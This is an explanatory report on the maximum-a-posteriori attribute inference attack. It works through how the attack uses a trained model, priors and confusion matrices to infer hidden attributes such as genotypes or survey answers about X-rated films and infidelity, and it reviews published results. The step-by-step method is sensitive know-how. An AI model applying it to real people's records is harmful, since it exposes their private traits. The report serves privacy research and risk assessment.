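# Inferring a hidden attribute from a trained classifier: the maximum-a-posteriori attack and the knowledge it assumes

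## What the attack tries to learn, and the ideas needed to follow it

An attribute inference attack uses a trained machine-learning model to infer a fact about a person that the attacker does not know. A standard example uses the General Social Survey, which collects the habits and attitudes of United States residents. One extract covers 51,020 people and includes basic demographic details along with answers to questions such as how happy people are in their marriage and whether they have watched an X-rated film in the last year. A user of BigML, an online service that trains and hosts models, published a model there that predicts marital happiness from the other answers. The attacker in this example knows everything one respondent told the survey, including how happy her marriage is, except her answer about X-rated films. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic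 Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) tests whether such a model helps the attacker infer that answer.

The model predicts happiness and takes the answer about films as an input, so its prediction may change when that answer changes. The attacker enters the respondent's known answers twice, once with "yes" in the film column and once with "no", and compares each prediction with the happiness she reported. The attacker then combines how well each value fits with how common it is among respondents in general to judge which is more likely.

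### Records, labels and access

A classifier, such as the marital-happiness model, assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, called labels. A regression model outputs a number instead, such as a drug dose. Either kind is a function f that takes a person's attributes x₁, x₂, …, x_d and returns a prediction.

A record is one person's row in the data, containing their attributes and the outcome that the model should predict. The sensitive attribute is the one the attacker wants to learn, which here is the answer about films. Papers usually write it as x₁. The target record is the row of the person under attack, complete except for that one entry. It may or may not be in the model's training data.

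Each target record has two labels. The true label, y, is the real outcome, and the predicted label, y′, is what the model returns. If a respondent told the survey that her marriage is unhappy, her true label is "unhappy", even if the model returns "happy". In the attack on the survey model, the attacker knows y from an outside source and obtains y′ by querying the model. Other attribute inference attacks start with less information. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who glimpses a health service's recommendation of insulin on a user's shared screen and uses it to narrow down the user's body mass index. This attacker has only the predicted label and does not know whether insulin was the right advice.

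Access to the model can also be black-box or white-box. A person with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while one with white-box access can download the model and inspect its structure or parameters. BigML let each model's owner choose which to offer. Black-box access is enough for the attack described above, because the attacker only submits a completed row and reads the label. Many services also return a confidence score, which estimates how likely the label is to be correct, but this attack does not use it.

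### Priors, Bayes' rule and the MAP guess

Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, used the same survey and found 20,314 people who had answered both the marriage and film questions. Of these, 4,002 said they had watched an X-rated film. The marginal prior of the sensitive attribute, which is its distribution ignoring all other attributes, is therefore 19.7% "yes" and 80.3% "no".

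The joint distribution records how often each combination of values occurs, so it contains more information than the marginal priors. Suppose 50 men and 50 women answer a survey question, and 20 of them answer "yes". Those 20 could be ten men and ten women, or eighteen men and two women. The marginal priors are the same in both cases, but the chance that a given man answered "yes" is 20% in the first and 36% in the second. An attacker who has only the marginal priors cannot tell which case applies.

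Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a prior in the light of evidence:

P(value | evidence) = P(evidence | value) × P(value) / P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose again that there are 100 respondents, 20 with the answer "yes" and 80 with "no". In this invented example, half of the "yes" group (10 people) and a quarter of the "no" group (20 people) report an unhappy marriage. If the attacker learns that a respondent is unhappily married, the probability of "yes" rises from 20% to 10 out of 30, or 33%.

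The maximum-a-posteriori guess, or MAP guess, is the value with the highest probability after this update. In the example it is still "no", at 67%. An attacker who ignored the prior and chose the answer that better explains an unhappy marriage would have picked "yes", since unhappiness is twice as common in that group. With an 80–20 split, the evidence has to be more than four times as likely under "yes" as under "no" before the MAP guess changes. Always choosing the most probable value gives the fewest wrong guesses on average if the probabilities are right, but it means the attacker will seldom guess a rare value.

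### Counting the model's errors and the attacker's

A model's mistakes matter to the attacker, because a poor fit between y and y′ means little if the model is often wrong anyway. A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each true label, how often the model predicts each label. For 100 respondents it might look like this:

| True label | Predicted "happy" | Predicted "unhappy" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
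| Happy | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Unhappy | 12 | 18 | 30 |

When the true label is "unhappy", this model returns "unhappy" in 18 cases out of 30, or 60%, and "happy" in the other 40%. The attacker uses such rates as an error term, which measures how well a predicted label fits the true label he already knows. A regression model has no confusion matrix, so the attacker uses the typical size of its errors instead, and a prediction far from the true number counts against the candidate value that produced it.

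Below, accuracy, precision and recall measure how well the attacker guesses the sensitive attribute, not how well the model predicts marriage. Suppose 20 of 100 respondents answered "yes", and the attacker guesses "yes" for 10 people and is right about 8 of them.

- Accuracy is the share of all guesses that are correct. The attacker has 8 correct "yes" guesses and 78 correct "no" guesses, so accuracy is 86%.
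- Precision is the share of "yes" guesses that are correct: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- Recall is the share of the real "yes" answers that the attacker finds: 8 out of 20, or 40%.

The majority guess, answering "no" for everybody without using the model, would be 80% accurate on the same people but would identify none of the "yes" answers. Readers can therefore learn very little about this kind of attack from its accuracy unless they know how the sensitive attribute is distributed.

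### Membership inference, face reconstruction and the name "model inversion"

Membership inference instead tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?*, the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, gives the example of a model trained on hospital records to predict when patients will be discharged. An attacker who establishes that someone's record was used learns that the person visited one of those hospitals during the period in question, even without learning anything from the record itself. In the marriage survey, the attacker may already know that the respondent took part, but not one of her answers, which is what he wants to learn. *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2023) describes a further attack, property inference, in which the attacker wants general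 facts about the training data, not facts about a particular person. The share of people with some sensitive trait would be one such fact.

Face reconstruction is harder to separate from attribute inference because the 2015 paper on the marriage survey introduced it too. The model is a face recognition system whose labels are people's names, and the attacker knows a name and wants a picture of that person. He has no partly completed record to start from. Each image in the experiments had roughly 10,000 pixel values, all of them unknown, so trying every combination was infeasible. Fredrikson and colleagues instead began with a blank image and adjusted it step by step to raise the model's confidence in the chosen name. For the simplest of the three models tested, skilled human judges could use the result to pick the right person out of a line-up about 95% of the time.

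This procedure produces a typical image for a label. Mehnaz and colleagues point out that it can count as a success without closely matching any specific training image, whereas attribute inference succeeds only if the attacker names the exact value for an individual. They also cite an earlier proof that more predictive classifiers are more vulnerable to this sort of reconstruction, because both predictive power and reconstruction depend on a strong link between inputs and labels. Their own experiments did not show that predictive power explained attribute inference in the same way, so if they are right, a finding about one attack does not carry over to the other.

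Both attacks have been called "model inversion", and Struppek and colleagues note that usage remains unsettled. The ICO applies the term to both. The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses it only for the reconstruction of class representatives and lists attribute inference separately. Jin and colleagues make a similar distinction. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks, treats attribute inference as a partial inversion that recovers selected hidden components of a record instead of the whole.

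The choice of word matters to anyone who reads a privacy assessment. The EU's data protection board, EDPB (2024), listed attribute inference and model inversion separately among the attacks a developer might test a model against, and it warned that passing a test is evidence of resistance to that attack only. A statement that a model "resists model inversion" may therefore refer to faces and leave survey answers or medical records unexamined. The subject here is attribute inference, and "model inversion" appears only where a source's title or wording requires it.

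### Origin, and what the attacker is assumed to hold

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues introduced the attack in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014). They studied warfarin, an anti-clotting drug whose proper dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly for genetic reasons. Existing linear regression models predicted a patient's dose from demographic details, medical history and two genetic markers. Researchers in this field often publish their models but not the patient data. Fredrikson and colleagues tested whether someone with the published model, a patient's background details and the patient's dose could infer a genetic marker. For one of the two markers, the attacker did clearly better than guessing the most common value. The attack uses the stable dose the patient reached in treatment, which is a true label. Jin and colleagues describe it as using the predicted dose, which would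 be a different and weaker starting point.

A year later Fredrikson and colleagues adapted the calculation to classifiers by replacing the regression error with a confusion matrix. They found that this version produced too many false "yes" guesses on the marriage survey. This report calls both versions of the calculation the Fredrikson attack. Mehnaz and colleagues abbreviate it as FJRMIA. *Taipan* (2026), a paper on attacks against graph data, still presents it as the foundation of attribute inference on tabular data.

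In its standard form, the Fredrikson attack assumes that the attacker holds the following:

- access to the model, at least enough to submit records and read the predicted labels;
- the rest of the target record, meaning every attribute except the sensitive one;
- the true label of the target record;
- the marginal priors, which give the possible values of each attribute, including the sensitive one, and how common each value is in the training data;
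- the model's error statistics, in the form of a confusion matrix for a classifier or the standard deviation of the errors for a regression model.

The 2014 study also tried a less informed attacker, who knew only the dose and the patient's age, race, height and weight. Neither attacker had the training data or the joint distribution it was drawn from. BigML published the marginal priors and the confusion matrix even for its black-box models, although Struppek and colleagues consider such information generally hard to obtain under realistic conditions.

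## How the attack computes its guess, step by step

Fredrikson and colleagues published the 2014 attack as two short algorithms, one for a model whose predictions are always correct and one for a model whose predictions are sometimes wrong. No real model is error-free, but the first algorithm is easier to follow, and the second differs from it mainly in one step.

### A model that never errs

If a model is always right, its output on a person's real record must equal that person's true label. A candidate record that produces any other label cannot be the real one. The attacker therefore proceeds as follows:

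1. He lists every complete record that agrees with the attributes he knows. If the sensitive attribute is the only gap, there is one such record for each of its possible values.
2. He runs the model on each record and discards those whose predicted label differs from the true label y.
3. If no record remains, he stops without a guess.
4. He weights each remaining record by the product of the marginal priors of its attribute values, adds up the weights of all records that share a sensitive value, and returns the value with the largest total.

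The addition in step 4 matters only when the attacker lacks other attributes as well. Suppose that he knows neither the respondent's answer about films nor whether she has children, that 20% of respondents answered "yes" about films, and that 70% have children. She reports an unhappy marriage. In this invented case there are four candidate records:

| Film answer | Children | Weight | Model's label |
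|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | Unhappy |
| Yes | No | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | Unhappy |
| No | Yes | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | Happy |
| No | No | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | Unhappy |

The attacker discards the record labelled "happy". The "yes" records then add up to 0.20 and the remaining "no" record has 0.24, so he guesses "no". Dividing each total by the sum of the two turns them into probabilities, and the probability of "yes" is 45%, up from 20%. The table leaves out the priors of the attributes he already knows, such as her age, because they would multiply every row by the same number.

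### A model that makes mistakes

Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues point out in *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks* that the warfarin model's output only approximates a patient's stable dose. An attacker who discarded every candidate record whose predicted dose differed from the patient's actual dose would usually discard all of them, including the real one, because the two doses hardly ever match exactly.

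The general algorithm keeps every candidate record and multiplies its weight by an error term, which the 2014 paper writes as π:

π(y, y′) = P(true label is y | model predicts y′)

The score of a candidate value v is then

score(v) = Σ π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × … × p_d(x_d)

Here pᵢ is the marginal prior of attribute i, and the sum runs over every record x that agrees with the known attributes and has v as its sensitive value. The attacker returns the value with the highest score.

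The confusion matrix for 100 respondents in the previous section supplies the error terms for the marriage example. The model labelled 25 people "unhappy", and 18 of them were, so π is 0.72 for a record that it labels "unhappy". It labelled 75 people "happy", but 12 of them were unhappy, so π is 0.16 for a record that it labels "happy". The score for "yes" is 0.72 × 0.20 = 0.144. The score for "no" is 0.72 × 0.24 + 0.16 × 0.56 = 0.262, because the record that the error-free algorithm discarded now has a weight of 0.16. The probability of "yes" falls from 45% to 35% because the model's mistakes make its output weaker evidence.

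When the sensitive attribute is the only gap, each value has a single candidate record and the known attributes cancel. The score shrinks to

score(v) = π(y, y′) × P(v)

where y′ is the label that the model returns for v. Mehnaz and colleagues use this short version, although with a different error term, and so do Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*. Mehnaz and colleagues still list the marginal priors of all the other attributes among the facts the attacker must hold. He does not need them in this case.

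Fredrikson and colleagues restated the algorithm in 2015 as a loop over the values of one unknown attribute. To handle several unknowns, they suggested looping over every combination of values. If implemented literally, this loop returns the highest-scoring combination, which may not contain the most probable sensitive value. Suppose one combination contains "yes" and scores 0.30, while two contain "no" and score 0.25 each. The literal loop returns "yes", but the 2014 method adds the scores for each sensitive value and returns "no", because 0.50 is greater than 0.30.

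### From Bayes' rule to the score

The attacker wants the probability of each sensitive value given everything he knows about the target, including the true label. For one unknown attribute, Bayes' rule gives

P(v | known attributes, y) ∝ P(v | known attributes) × P(y | v, known attributes)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The denominator is the same for every v, so it cannot change which value comes out on top.

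Without the joint distribution, the attacker does not know either factor on the right-hand side. He does not know how common a "yes" is among people of the target's age, sex and education, or how often such people are unhappily married. The score replaces each factor with a substitute that rests on an assumption.

The attacker uses the marginal prior P(v) in place of P(v | known attributes). Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) justify this by the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p log₂ p summed over all possible outcomes, measures how uncertain the distribution leaves us. The principle is to choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits the known facts, since any other would build in a pattern for which there is no evidence. They cite the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who called such a prior "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

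When the attacker knows only the marginal priors, this choice always makes the attributes independent. The entropy of a joint distribution cannot exceed the sum of the entropies of its attributes, and it equals that sum only if they are independent. In the earlier example of 50 men and 50 women, 20 people answered "yes". The entropy is 1.72 bits, the maximum possible, if ten of those 20 were men and ten were women, compared with 1.59 bits if eighteen were men and two were women. An attacker who follows the principle therefore assumes ten men and ten women.

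Fredrikson and colleagues apply the principle to the label as well as the attributes, which gives

p(x, y) = p(y) × p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × … × p_d(x_d)

This prior treats the label as independent of every attribute, so by itself it would make learning that a respondent is unhappily married useless for guessing her answer on films. The attacker recovers the connection from the model, which was trained on data containing the real relationship between attributes and label. In the error-free algorithm, the attacker does this by discarding the records that the model labels wrongly, and in the general algorithm, by using the error term. The factor p(y) is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the guess.

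The attacker uses the error term in place of P(y | v, known attributes). The term conditions only on the model's prediction, so he assumes that the attributes give no further information about the true label once the prediction is known, and that the model is equally reliable for everyone who receives the same prediction. If the model were right about 90% of the older respondents it labels "unhappy" and 60% of the younger ones, he would apply the same average rate to both. The 2014 paper derives this step from the independence of its prior and does not present it as a separate assumption.

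Jayaraman and Evans call mutual independence "a very strong assumption" and note that when attributes are correlated, the attack must use the conditional prior, P(v | known attributes), instead of P(v).

### What "optimal" means here

In slides presented in 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues describe the algorithm as "optimal given the available information", and their 2015 paper states that it minimises the attacker's rate of wrong guesses. Their 2014 paper is more careful, claiming the lowest expected error rate only under the maximum-entropy prior, that is, among people whose attributes really are independent. Fredrikson and colleagues add that it is easy to construct joint distributions for which the marginal priors carry little useful information. The true error rate can then be far from the one the algorithm minimises, and the attack may perform poorly.

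The algorithm also doesn't check the independent prior against how often the model returns each label, which the confusion matrix shows. If the attacker generated records from this prior and ran them through the model, the labels might come out in quite different proportions, and he would know that the prior was wrong.

An optimal guess can still be nearly worthless. Fredrikson and colleagues describe a model that only compares its single input with a fixed constant. Suppose the input is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the model outputs a label showing whether the input exceeds 500. The label rules out half the numbers, so the attacker's chance of guessing correctly rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. No method could do better with the same information, because the model discards nearly everything about its input.

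### The error term when the label is a number

For a regression model, Fredrikson and colleagues make the usual assumption that the true outcome equals the prediction plus a random error, and that the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The error term is the height of that curve at the gap between the known outcome and the prediction:

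π(y, y′) = exp(−(y − y′)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

The π under the square root is the constant 3.14…, and the whole denominator is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can ignore it. Regression software normally estimates σ from the training data, and researchers often publish σ with the model.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, note that if all values are equally common, the attacker chooses the value with the smallest error, and σ makes no difference. With unequal priors, σ determines how much evidence the attacker needs to choose a less common value over a more common one.

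Suppose 20% of patients carry a rare variant of a gene and 80% carry the common one. For a particular patient, the model predicts a dose of 40 with the rare variant and 30 with the common one, and the actual dose is 36. The rare variant fits better, but it must fit more than four times as well to outweigh the prior. If σ is 5, it fits only 1.5 times as well, and the attacker guesses the common variant. If σ is 2, it fits 12 times as well, and the attacker guesses the rare one. The attacker switches to the rare variant at doses above 38.5 when σ is 5, and above 35.6 when σ is 2.

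The 2014 slides illustrate the calculation with three candidate records for a patient whose known dose is 42.0. The records differ in medical history and in both genetic markers.

| Predicted dose | Weight |
|---|---|
| 49.7 | 0.23 |
| 42.0 | 0.75 |
| 39.2 | 0.01 |

The record with a prediction of 39.2 receives far less weight than the one with 49.7, even though 39.2 is closer to the known dose. The Gaussian term alone would give the 39.2 record more weight, so the difference must come from the marginal priors. That record carries two uncommon variants of one of the genes.

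Yeom and colleagues also derive how often the attacker guesses correctly in the simplest case, with two equally common values whose predictions always differ by τ. He goes wrong only when the error carries the true outcome past the midpoint between the two predictions. His success rate is

½ + ½ erf(τ / (2√2 σ))

where erf is the error function, a standard function that gives areas under the bell curve. If τ equals σ, he is right 69% of the time. The rate rises to 84% when τ is twice σ and 98% when it is four times σ. If τ is zero, he is right half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

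### The number of queries

An attacker who is missing one attribute needs one query for each possible value. The 2015 experiments needed two queries per person for the marriage survey and four for a survey by the news site FiveThirtyEight, where the attacker was missing two yes-or-no answers and had to try every combination. Several machine-learning services charged by the query at the time, so needing so few queries also kept the attack cheap.

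Each additional attribute the attacker doesn't know multiplies the number of candidate records by the number of values that attribute can take. In the warfarin data, one genetic marker has three possible combinations of variants and the other has six, so an attacker who knows neither has 18 candidate records to consider. If he also didn't know ten yes-or-no items of medical history, there would be 18,432.

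If the list of candidate records grows too long, Fredrikson and colleagues suggest drawing a random sample from it. They did not need to do this themselves, because most of the warfarin attributes had only a few possible values and they sorted continuous ones, such as age and weight, into ranges. With a linear model, the attacker can also avoid going through the records one at a time. The model's prediction is a sum of separate contributions from each attribute, so he can combine the distributions of the unknown contributions directly by convolution. If he has the published formula, he can calculate every prediction himself and needs no queries.

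### Two definitions of the error term

In the 2014 attack, the error term is the probability of the true label given the predicted one. When Fredrikson and colleagues adapted the attack to classifiers in 2015, they used the reverse, the probability of the predicted label given the true one. (Their separate white-box version for decision trees uses counts of training records instead.) The reversal can change the guess when the error term comes from a confusion matrix, but not when it is Gaussian, because the Gaussian formula depends only on the distance between the true and predicted values.

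The following invented example has 1,000 training records and two labels, A and B:

| True label | Predicted A | Predicted B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| B | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |

The sensitive value "yes" has a prior probability of 0.2. The target's true label is B. The model predicts B if the attacker fills in "yes" and A if he fills in "no".

In the 2014 form, the attacker divides by the column totals. Of the 360 records that the model labelled B, 300 really were B, so the error term for "yes" is 0.833. Of the 640 that it labelled A, 100 were really B, so the error term for "no" is 0.156. In the 2015 form, the attacker divides by the row total. Of the 400 records whose true label is B, the model labelled 300 as B and 100 as A, so the error terms are 0.75 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no".

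| Candidate value | Prior | 2014 error term | 2014 score | 2015 error term | 2015 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.2 | 0.833 | **0.167** | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| No | 0.8 | 0.156 | 0.125 | 0.25 | **0.20** |

The 2014 form guesses "yes" and the 2015 form guesses "no", for the same person, model and prior. Bayes' rule shows where the two part ways:

P(y′ | y) = P(y | y′) × P(y′) / P(y)

The left side is the 2015 error term, and P(y | y′) is the 2014 one. P(y) is how common the target's true label is, here 0.4, and it is the same for every candidate. P(y′) is how often the model returns the label that a candidate leads to, which is 0.36 for B and 0.64 for A. The 2015 form therefore multiplies the score of "yes" by 0.36/0.4, or 0.9, and the score of "no" by 0.64/0.4, or 1.6. The factor for "no" is larger because "no" leads to the label that the model returns more often, which is not evidence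 about this person.

The 2014 form is the posterior under the attack's own assumptions. Bayes' rule uses the probability of the evidence given the candidate value, and the evidence here is the true label. The attacker calculates the predicted label from the candidate value, so the predicted label goes after the vertical bar, as part of the condition. Dividing the 2014 scores by their sum gives "yes" a posterior probability of 57%. Doing the same with the 2015 scores gives it 43%.

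In this example, the two forms give different guesses only if the prior probability of "yes" lies between 15.8% and 25%. They always give the same guess if the model never errs, if it returns every label equally often, or if every candidate value leads to the same prediction.

The reversal may come from a loosely worded sentence in the 2014 paper. The paper's formula conditions on the predicted label, but its text describes the weight as "the probability that f behaves as observed" when the true label is the known one, which is the 2015 definition. Jayaraman and Evans, like Mehnaz and colleagues, present the attack in its 2015 form. A weak result for that form on a classifier does not show how well the 2014 form would have done.

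An attacker with the raw counts can calculate either error term. Some published matrices give only percentages within each true label, so the attacker also needs to know how common the labels are. In the example, the model labels 75% of true Bs and 10% of true As as B. With a prior of 0.4 for label B, the 2014 term is (0.75 × 0.4) / (0.75 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6) = 0.833. Later calculations use the 2014 term.

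### When the model's answer does not change

Suppose the model in the example predicts B for both "yes" and "no". The error term is 0.833 for each, so the scores are 0.833 × 0.2 and 0.833 × 0.8. Dividing each score by their sum gives 0.2 and 0.8, which is the prior. If the model had predicted A for both values, the error term would be 0.156 for each and the result would be the same. Whenever the model predicts the same label for every candidate value, the error term cancels and the attack becomes the majority guess, whether or not the prediction is correct.

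This also holds if other attributes are missing and the model's output depends on those but not on the sensitive one. The total over the other attributes is then the same for every sensitive value, so only the priors distinguish the values. The one difference with the error-free algorithm is that it discards all the candidate records and makes no guess if they all lead to the same wrong label.

How often the prediction changes is therefore a limit on what the attacker can gain. Wu and colleagues calculated this limit for an idealised case, in which all attributes and labels have two values, every combination of attributes is equally common, the model never errs and the attacker knows everything except the sensitive attribute. He queries the model with both values. If the outputs differ, he picks the value that produces the true label and is certainly right. If they match, he gives a fixed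 answer and is right half the time. Wu and colleagues call the share of records in which a change to the attribute changes the output its influence, and the attacker's success rate is

½ + ½ × influence

No other method does better under these conditions. One extreme is a model that outputs whether a person gave an even or an odd number of "yes" answers. Changing any answer changes the output, so the influence is 1 and the attacker is always right. The other extreme is a model that returns one label for a single combination of answers and the opposite label for all others. With ten attributes, each has an influence of 1/512, and the attacker is right 50.1% of the time.

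High influence can also make the attack fragile if the attacker's background knowledge contains mistakes. With the even-or-odd model, a single wrong answer among those he believes he knows reverses his guess. If there are ten attributes and each of the nine known ones has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, his success rate drops from 100% to 69%, according to the formula Wu and colleagues derive for this case.

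With an uneven prior, a change in the prediction may still not be enough. For a yes-or-no attribute, the attacker guesses "yes" only if

π(y, y′ for "yes") / π(y, y′ for "no") > P("no") / P("yes")

The confusion matrix determines the left side's maximum value. In the example with labels A and B, the maximum is 0.833/0.156 = 5.3 for people whose true label is B and 5.1 for those whose true label is A. If fewer than 15.8% of people have the sensitive value, the right side is always larger, and the attack will never guess "yes" for anyone. Missing attributes do not raise this maximum, because they only lead the attack to average the error terms. Anyone with the confusion matrix and the prior can check this before running any queries.

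The check also shows that the two definitions of the error term can allow a "yes" guess for opposite groups. With the invented marriage matrix and the real prior of 19.7% for "yes", the ratio has to exceed 4.1 for the attacker to guess "yes". In the 2014 form, the ratio can reach 4.5 for respondents who report an unhappy marriage but only 3.0 for those who report a happy one, so he can guess "yes" only for the unhappily married. In the 2015 form, it can reach only 1.5 for the unhappily married but 9.0 for the happily married, so he can guess "yes" only for the happily married.

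## What the first tests found

In the 2014 warfarin study, the attack worked well on one gene but gained no accuracy on the other. The versions of the first gene are almost equally common, so even weak evidence can change the attacker's guess. About three-quarters of patients have the same version of the second gene, so only strong evidence can change the guess.

### The warfarin patients

Fredrikson and colleagues used records that the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium had collected at 21 sites in nine countries. The dataset was public in de-identified form, but it resembles many medical datasets that researchers keep private. Fredrikson's team removed patients with a missing result for either gene, trained a linear dosing model on 2,644 of the rest, and held out another 853 for validation.

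The target genes are VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Each person has two copies of each gene. VKORC1 has two variants in this study, G and A, so there are three possible combinations, or genotypes. In their slides, Fredrikson and colleagues give the shares as 36% G/G, 34% A/G and 30% A/A. CYP2C9 has three variants and therefore six genotypes, one of which accounts for 75% of patients. The majority guess is therefore right 36% of the time for VKORC1 and 75% for CYP2C9.

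One of the two attackers knew only the stable dose and basic demographic details, while the other knew the whole record except the gene to be inferred. In the dissertation *Machine Learning for Risk Prediction and Privacy in Electronic Health Records*, Lantz (2016), a co-author of the study, describes the second attacker as missing only the predicted genotype, which implies that this attacker knew the other gene.

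Fredrikson and colleagues also wanted to know how well anyone could predict the genes from this kind of data. For each gene they trained a multinomial logistic regression, a standard linear method for predicting which of several categories a person belongs to. Their "ideal" predictor, as they call it, is a useful comparison but not an upper limit, because the attack beat it on one measure.

### One gene exposed, the other apparently not

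The better-informed attacker guessed VKORC1 correctly for about 58% of the training patients, 22 percentage points above the majority guess and about 5 points below the ideal predictor.

The attack had a higher area under the ROC curve (AUC) than the ideal predictor. AUC measures how well a method separates people who have a value from people who do not, and always guessing the most common value does not raise the score. Guessing without evidence scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Fredrikson and colleagues conclude that the attack was better at recognising rare genotypes but slightly worse overall.

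Lantz gives exact figures for a version of the attack that leaves out the prior and picks whichever genotype best explains the dose:

| Gene | Attacker's background knowledge | Accuracy, training patients | Accuracy, validation patients | AUC, training patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKORC1 | Age, race, height, weight | 53.2% | 51.9% | 0.73 |
| VKORC1 | Everything but the gene | 57.7% | 55.0% | 0.76 |
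| CYP2C9 | Age, race, height, weight | 40.9% | 41.0% | 0.67 |
| CYP2C9 | Everything but the gene | 51.7% | 52.2% | 0.71 |

The prior makes little difference for VKORC1, because its three genotypes are almost equally common. Most of the gain came from the dose and four basic facts about the patient. The rest of the record added less than five points.

Neither the full attack with the prior nor the ideal predictor beat the majority guess for CYP2C9. In one test the attack was 0.2 points worse, which Fredrikson and colleagues attribute to the attacker's approximate priors and error statistics. They conclude that linear models predict CYP2C9 poorly, and that an attack on a linear model therefore does too.

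Lantz's figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Without the prior, the attacker is right about CYP2C9 far less often than the majority guess, but an AUC of 0.67 or 0.71 means his guesses contain information about the gene. When Lantz restored the prior, accuracy returned to roughly the level of the majority guess and the AUC fell to 0.54. The dose therefore carries some evidence about CYP2C9, but the prior mostly overrides it.

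The consortium's published dosing formula, which appears in the slides by Fredrikson and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. It predicts the square root of the dose. Two copies of VKORC1's A variant lower the prediction by 1.70, and two copies of the CYP2C9 *3 variant lower it by 2.33, so a change in CYP2C9 can move the prediction further than a change in VKORC1. But the five less common CYP2C9 genotypes together account for a quarter of the patients, an average of 5% each. For the attacker to choose a genotype with a 5% share, it would have to explain the dose 15 times as well as the most common CYP2C9 genotype, whereas the least common VKORC1 genotype would have to explain it only 1.2 times as well as the most common VKORC1 genotype.

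The CYP2C9 result should therefore not reassure patients who carry a rare variant. An attacker who wants to find them and can tolerate many wrong guesses could leave out the prior, as Lantz did.

### Patients whose records were not used

Fredrikson and colleagues found that the attack was slightly more accurate for patients in the training data than for those in the validation group, by 3 points for VKORC1 and 1.5 points for CYP2C9. Across 100 other divisions of the data, the training patients remained easier to attack on average (p < 0.01). Lantz's version of the attack was a little more accurate on CYP2C9 for the validation patients, as the table shows, but he traced this to the particular division of the data. Across 100 other divisions, his attack was also more accurate for the training patients.

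The gap is small compared with the attacker's overall gain. With full background knowledge, the attacker in Lantz's table guesses VKORC1 correctly for 55% of the validation patients, 19 percentage points better than always guessing the most common value. Most of this gain comes from a general relationship between gene and dose, so the attack also affects patients who never gave the researchers their data. Fredrikson and colleagues nevertheless treated the gap as a leak about the training patients, and tested whether differential privacy, which adds random noise during training, could close it.

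Lantz also tested an attacker who holds the de-identified dataset instead of the model. This attacker looks for rows that match the patient's background and dose, then picks the most common genotype among them. If no row matches, he uses the majority guess. He guessed VKORC1 correctly for at least 97% of the training patients but only 37% to 38% of the validation patients.

For people outside the dataset, the model was therefore more useful to an attacker than a search through the rows. The data still reveals at least as much as the model, since anyone with the data could train the same model. For patients in the training data, publishing the model instead of the rows reduced the attacker's success rate from near certainty to a little over half.

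### Two decision trees from a public marketplace

Fredrikson and colleagues published their tests on classifiers at CCS, a computer-security conference, in 2015. They attacked two decision trees that users had made available on BigML. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question and the last answer leads to a label. Every record follows exactly one path, meaning one complete route through the tree.

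One tree was trained on data from a survey that FiveThirtyEight commissioned in 2014 for an article on whether people who take risks prefer their steak cooked differently. The survey asked 553 people about steak, smoking, gambling and other habits, and whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The answer about cheating was the sensitive attribute. Fredrikson and colleagues removed people who had skipped that question or the one about steak, which left 332 records.

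The other was the marital-happiness tree, trained on the General Social Survey (GSS). The sensitive attribute was the answer about X-rated films. The researchers had 16,127 usable records, fewer than Mehnaz and colleagues later found in the same survey. Both surveys were public, so they could check the guesses against the real answers.

They downloaded the trees and ran two attacks on every record: the black-box Fredrikson attack and a new white-box attack that also uses the tree's structure. They compared these with tossing a coin, with the majority guess, and with an "ideal" attacker who has a decision tree trained on the same data to predict the sensitive answer directly. All figures are percentages:

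| Method | Steak: accuracy | Steak: precision | Steak: recall | GSS: accuracy | GSS: precision | GSS: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | 86.4 | 100.0 | 21.1 | 80.3 | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Black-box attack | 85.8 | 85.7 | 21.1 | 80.0 | 38.8 | 1.0 |
| Ideal attacker | 99.8 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 80.3 | 61.5 | 2.3 |
| Majority guess | 82.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Coin toss | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

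BigML's users had trained these trees on the entire datasets, so every person in the table is a training member.

### The black-box attack

In the steak survey, the percentages correspond to 57 people who said they had cheated. The black-box attacker guessed "yes" for 14 people and was right about 12 of them. The attacker's accuracy was about 3 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would give.

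On the GSS, the same attack was close to useless. About 3,200 people had answered "yes", and the attacker found about 32 of them. He also guessed "yes" for about 50 people who had answered "no", so most of his "yes" guesses were wrong. His accuracy was 80.0%, below the 82.0% listed for the majority guess.

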